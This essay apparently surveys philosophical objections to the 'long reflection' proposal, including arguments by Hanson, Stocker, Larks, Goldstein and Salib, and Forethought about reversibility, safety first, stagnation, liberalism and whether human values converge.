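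If people grow used to the authority, as Hanson expects in step 4, its yearly chance of ending should fall as it ages. If that chance starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the authority has about a 13 percent chance of lasting forever. His conclusion depends on whether old authorities are harder to end than new ones.

The national emergencies that American presidents declared between 1979 and 2001 provide some evidence on this. They ended at a rate of about 10 percent a year in their first five years and less than 4 percent a year after that. Hanson would predict this pattern, but it doesn't prove that emergencies become harder to end with age. The easy ones end first, and those that remain may have been hard to end from the start.

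The veto in step 5 has some basis in Ord's book, where he suggests requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others. In his account, humanity could act on each question once it was confident enough, so no single vote would end the reflection. But a minority that could block every major step would have nearly the same power as one that could veto the end of the reflection. The whaling ban has lasted four decades under a similar supermajority rule.

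### Which changes count as irreversible

One reply to Hanson is that a long reflection needs to bar only changes that are irreversible in principle. People could still do many things that would be extremely hard to undo, as long as undoing them remained possible and society kept looking for the truth about its values. An authority that forbade so little might not need to be very powerful.

Hanson answers that reversibility depends on resources and coordination, and that with enough of both, people could perhaps undo anything short of total extinction. No law of nature prevents a return from farming to hunting and gathering, for example, but wild food could not feed billions of people. A rule against changes that are irreversible in principle would therefore have allowed farming, one of the largest unchosen changes in history. The same rule could also forbid too much. A language that dies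 without a record is gone for good, but few people would want a world authority to prevent that.

Hanson is right that reversibility comes in degrees, but that doesn't rule out drawing a line. Speed also comes in degrees, and speed limits work reasonably well. Who draws the line and how much discretion they have matter more. Ord's standard covers any action that could "plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". Officials who applied those words directly could claim authority over a new religion or a change in family size.

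A short list would give them much less room. Governments could forbid building superintelligence and settling other star systems, and require a new agreement to add anything to it. But a list would miss the slow changes Hanson describes, so people's values might drift for reasons unrelated to reflection. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. But farming spread over thousands of years and nobody stopped it, although early farmers had no way to coordinate across continents and people today have some.

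### Can safety come before reflection?

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects to the order of Ord's stages.

1. A long reflection can begin only when the risk of extinction is close to zero.
2. Getting the risk that low takes momentous and irreversible decisions. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons.
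3. Whether to make such decisions is exactly what people would need to reflect on.
4. So humanity cannot postpone those decisions until it has reflected.

He applies the same reasoning to human nature. MacAskill hoped that people might have made themselves more intelligent by the time they reflected, but whether to alter human beings in this way is surely one of the questions he would want them to consider. EA Forum's *Long reflection* concludes that safety and keeping options open constantly trade off against each other, so it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages.

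Stocker doesn't beg the question, because he gives reasons for each step that a supporter of the reflection could accept. But step 2 comes close to assuming that only an unlimited and permanent authority can make the world safe. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of nuclear missiles under a treaty, with no authority above them, and the inspections ended on schedule. The treaty only reduced the danger, though, and a long reflection would require nearly eliminating it.

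How low existential risk must be before the reflection begins depends on how long the reflection lasts. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in this century at one in six, or about 0.18 percent a year. To keep the total risk over 10,000 years below 10 percent, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.001 percent, more than 170 times lower. For a reflection of 200 years, about 0.05 percent would be enough, only three or four times lower than Ord's estimate. Stocker's objection is therefore much stronger against the longer versions, because the safer the world has to be beforehand, the more likely it is that people must first accept institutions they cannot later undo.

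Ord concedes part of this. *The Precipice* says that humanity may keep more options open overall by locking in a few constraints, and suggests a commitment like a constitution, which later generations could change only with great difficulty. In his reply to Dai, Ord called the order of safety first and reflection second a simplification. Dai thinks the order may even be backwards. He argues that people are bad at philosophy and overconfident about it, so they could derail the reflection or end it too soon, and that they will not be secure until they have corrected most of these flaws. Ord would still deal with the current dangers before starting the reflection.

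Stocker also doubts that people would keep a reflection going once it had begun. He argues that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that it would have no reason to wait, and that if everybody expected someone to break away, the reflection would almost certainly fail. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. Barnett makes a similar argument about AI. Whether breaking away is worthwhile depends on how much a group would gain and how likely it is to be stopped, but neither Stocker nor Barnett estimates these.

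He is more persuasive about the sacrifice. He reckons that during a reflection of 10,000 years, 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for descendants more distant from them than ancient Egypt is from people today. Ord's version would require less sacrifice, because most progress would continue. But if superintelligence could cure most diseases, the people who waited for it would give up a great deal, and many would vote to stop waiting.

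### Growth and moral thinking

A long reflection might also damage the thinking it is supposed to improve, as Larks (2022) argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*.

1. People learn to think carefully partly because war, business and engineering punish those who misunderstand the world.
2. A long reflection would remove much of this pressure by restricting growth, conflict and expansion.
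3. Ideas would then spread more because they were enjoyable, won approval or helped people punish dissenters, and less because they were true.
4. So people would become worse at the moral thinking that the reflection was for.

Larks adds that when an economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense. People would use moral arguments to claim a larger share, having decided on their conclusions in advance.

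Step 2 assumes that economic growth would stop. Larks acknowledges this, and calls harsh limits on growth a natural interpretation of the proposal, one that later generations might choose. Larks also admits that MacAskill never clearly asks for such limits. The argument is therefore a warning about one way the plan could go wrong. The general version would be that moral thinking gets worse as growth slows and competition weakens.

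The historical evidence for that claim is mixed. Larks points to Japan, which largely shut out the world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, produced no great advance. But ancient Greece, India and China produced philosophy that people still study, even though their economies grew very slowly by modern standards. This is evidence that moral thinking can do without rapid growth. Since those were also periods of frequent war and rivalry between states, it doesn't show whether moral thinking needs competition.

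Lukas Gloor, commenting on Larks, raises a related concern that does not depend on growth. Gloor argues that people often become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. If a reflection began only after humanity had dealt with its most urgent problems, people might form quite different values, which Gloor thinks could be better or worse.

MacAskill wanted to keep one form of competition by letting people move to the societies they preferred. He also wanted to stop any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly through laws limiting a country's population. Larks points out that the two ideas conflict, because such a law would close the most attractive countries to newcomers. The United States might have to stop immigration immediately. Population limits would also be very difficult to enforce on a great power, so this part of MacAskill's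 plan gives more support to Hanson's fear of a world government than delaying a few technologies does.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), doubt that a free society could hold a long reflection that differed from its ordinary life.

1. Liberal societies grow, and growth brings radical change. At 3 percent a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years.
2. A 200-year reflection could prepare for such change only by first blocking it, which means blocking even modest growth.
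3. If the reflection allows growth, it is what liberal societies already do, since they have debated and revised their values for centuries.
4. So a long reflection is either illiberal or nothing new.

Step 2 treats every large change as one the reflection must prevent, so it leaves out a society that lets its economy grow while delaying a few technologies. Such a society would change enormously in 200 years, but its people could still think about their values, as people did during the Industrial Revolution.

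Ord would accept much of step 3. He sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy moral improvement of the past three thousand years, through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He would add a delay of superintelligence and of settlement across the galaxy. That makes his proposal close to a very long AI pause combined with a ban on interstellar travel, and Goldstein and Salib reasonably ask how a liberal society would enforce it. Their argument could avoid assuming an end to growth by claiming instead that controls become more illiberal as more of a society's possible growth depends on the forbidden technologies. If superintelligence would supply most future growth, delaying it for centuries would require very strict controls.

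Over thousands of years, growth would have to slow anyway. After 1,000 years at 3 percent, the economy would be about seven trillion times its present size. Assadi notes that if people can extract only so much wealth from fixed resources, income per person must eventually stop growing. A reflection as long as Ord would like might therefore take place mostly in a stagnant economy even if nobody restricted growth. That possibility makes the warning about stagnation more relevant to his version than to a reflection of one or two centuries.

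Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the reflection to a superintelligent AI, which could do millions of years of human thinking in an hour. A government could force people to obey the AI's conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them in public, where it might persuade few people. Ord avoids this choice because his reflection comes before superintelligence. MacAskill had already said in 2018 that telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". He wanted AI systems to supply arguments and people to make the judgements, at least at first.

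### What the supporters assume

Supporters of the long reflection also beg the question if they define the right values as those people would hold after a good enough reflection, and a good enough reflection as one that arrives at the right values. Ord told Dai that if humanity removes the traps where it could get stuck and allows enough time, "we should get there". He cites the moral progress of the past three thousand years as evidence, so he is not simply assuming his conclusion. But his claim is hard to test, since anyone could blame a failure on a trap that nobody had removed.

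MacAskill himself has become more doubtful. In 2018 he hoped that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, argues against expecting this even under good conditions. People now agree that health and wealth are good, largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, someone who wanted as much pleasure as possible and someone who wanted people to get what they prefer would build very different worlds. Reflection could also drive people apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

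The same essay calls past moral progress weak evidence. People today judge history by values that the same history gave them, so the changes look like progress to them. In addition, some of the clearest improvements happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

The long reflection can work even if people's values don't fully converge. Forethought thinks a compromise between people with different values is more likely than convergence to lead to a very good future, and in 2018 MacAskill imagined different parts of civilisation devoted to different ideals. But people would have to keep such a bargain for a very long time, and someone might have to enforce it.

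That raises the question of whether the guardians of a reflection would step down. Forethought suggests that a viatopia should keep a wide variety of futures possible, and that its structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Structures that would protect people from a would-be dictator could also protect officials from people who thought the reflection had gone on long enough. Ord's informal version seems to avoid this problem because it has no formal structure and therefore no guardians, but somebody would still have to look for secret superintelligence projects, possibly for thousands of years.

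In 2018 Gloor made a similar point, which MichaelA quotes at length, about the argument that humanity should survive first and leave moral questions to its descendants. The argument works best if modest and careful altruists end up in control, but in that case most bad futures "will already have been averted". People who worry about the future mostly worry that someone else will be in control.

The Roman dictators are some evidence that guardians can step down. But a dictator usually had a task that visibly ended, and nobody could see as clearly when humanity had finished working out what is valuable. Stocker suggests that people might come to enjoy a 10,000-year philosophy project and never want to stop. Supporters could reduce this danger by making every restriction lapse unless each generation renewed it, though one impatient generation could then end the reflection for all later ones.

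MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests something far shorter. When AI development crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause its most advanced work for one month while governments negotiated treaties on AI and on other problems caused by rapid progress. A month is too short for people to grow attached to a world without change or for the economy to suffer much, but it is also far too short to settle what is valuable. The delegates would mostly decide who makes later decisions and under what rules, and Stocker would point out that those are already some of the largest decisions.
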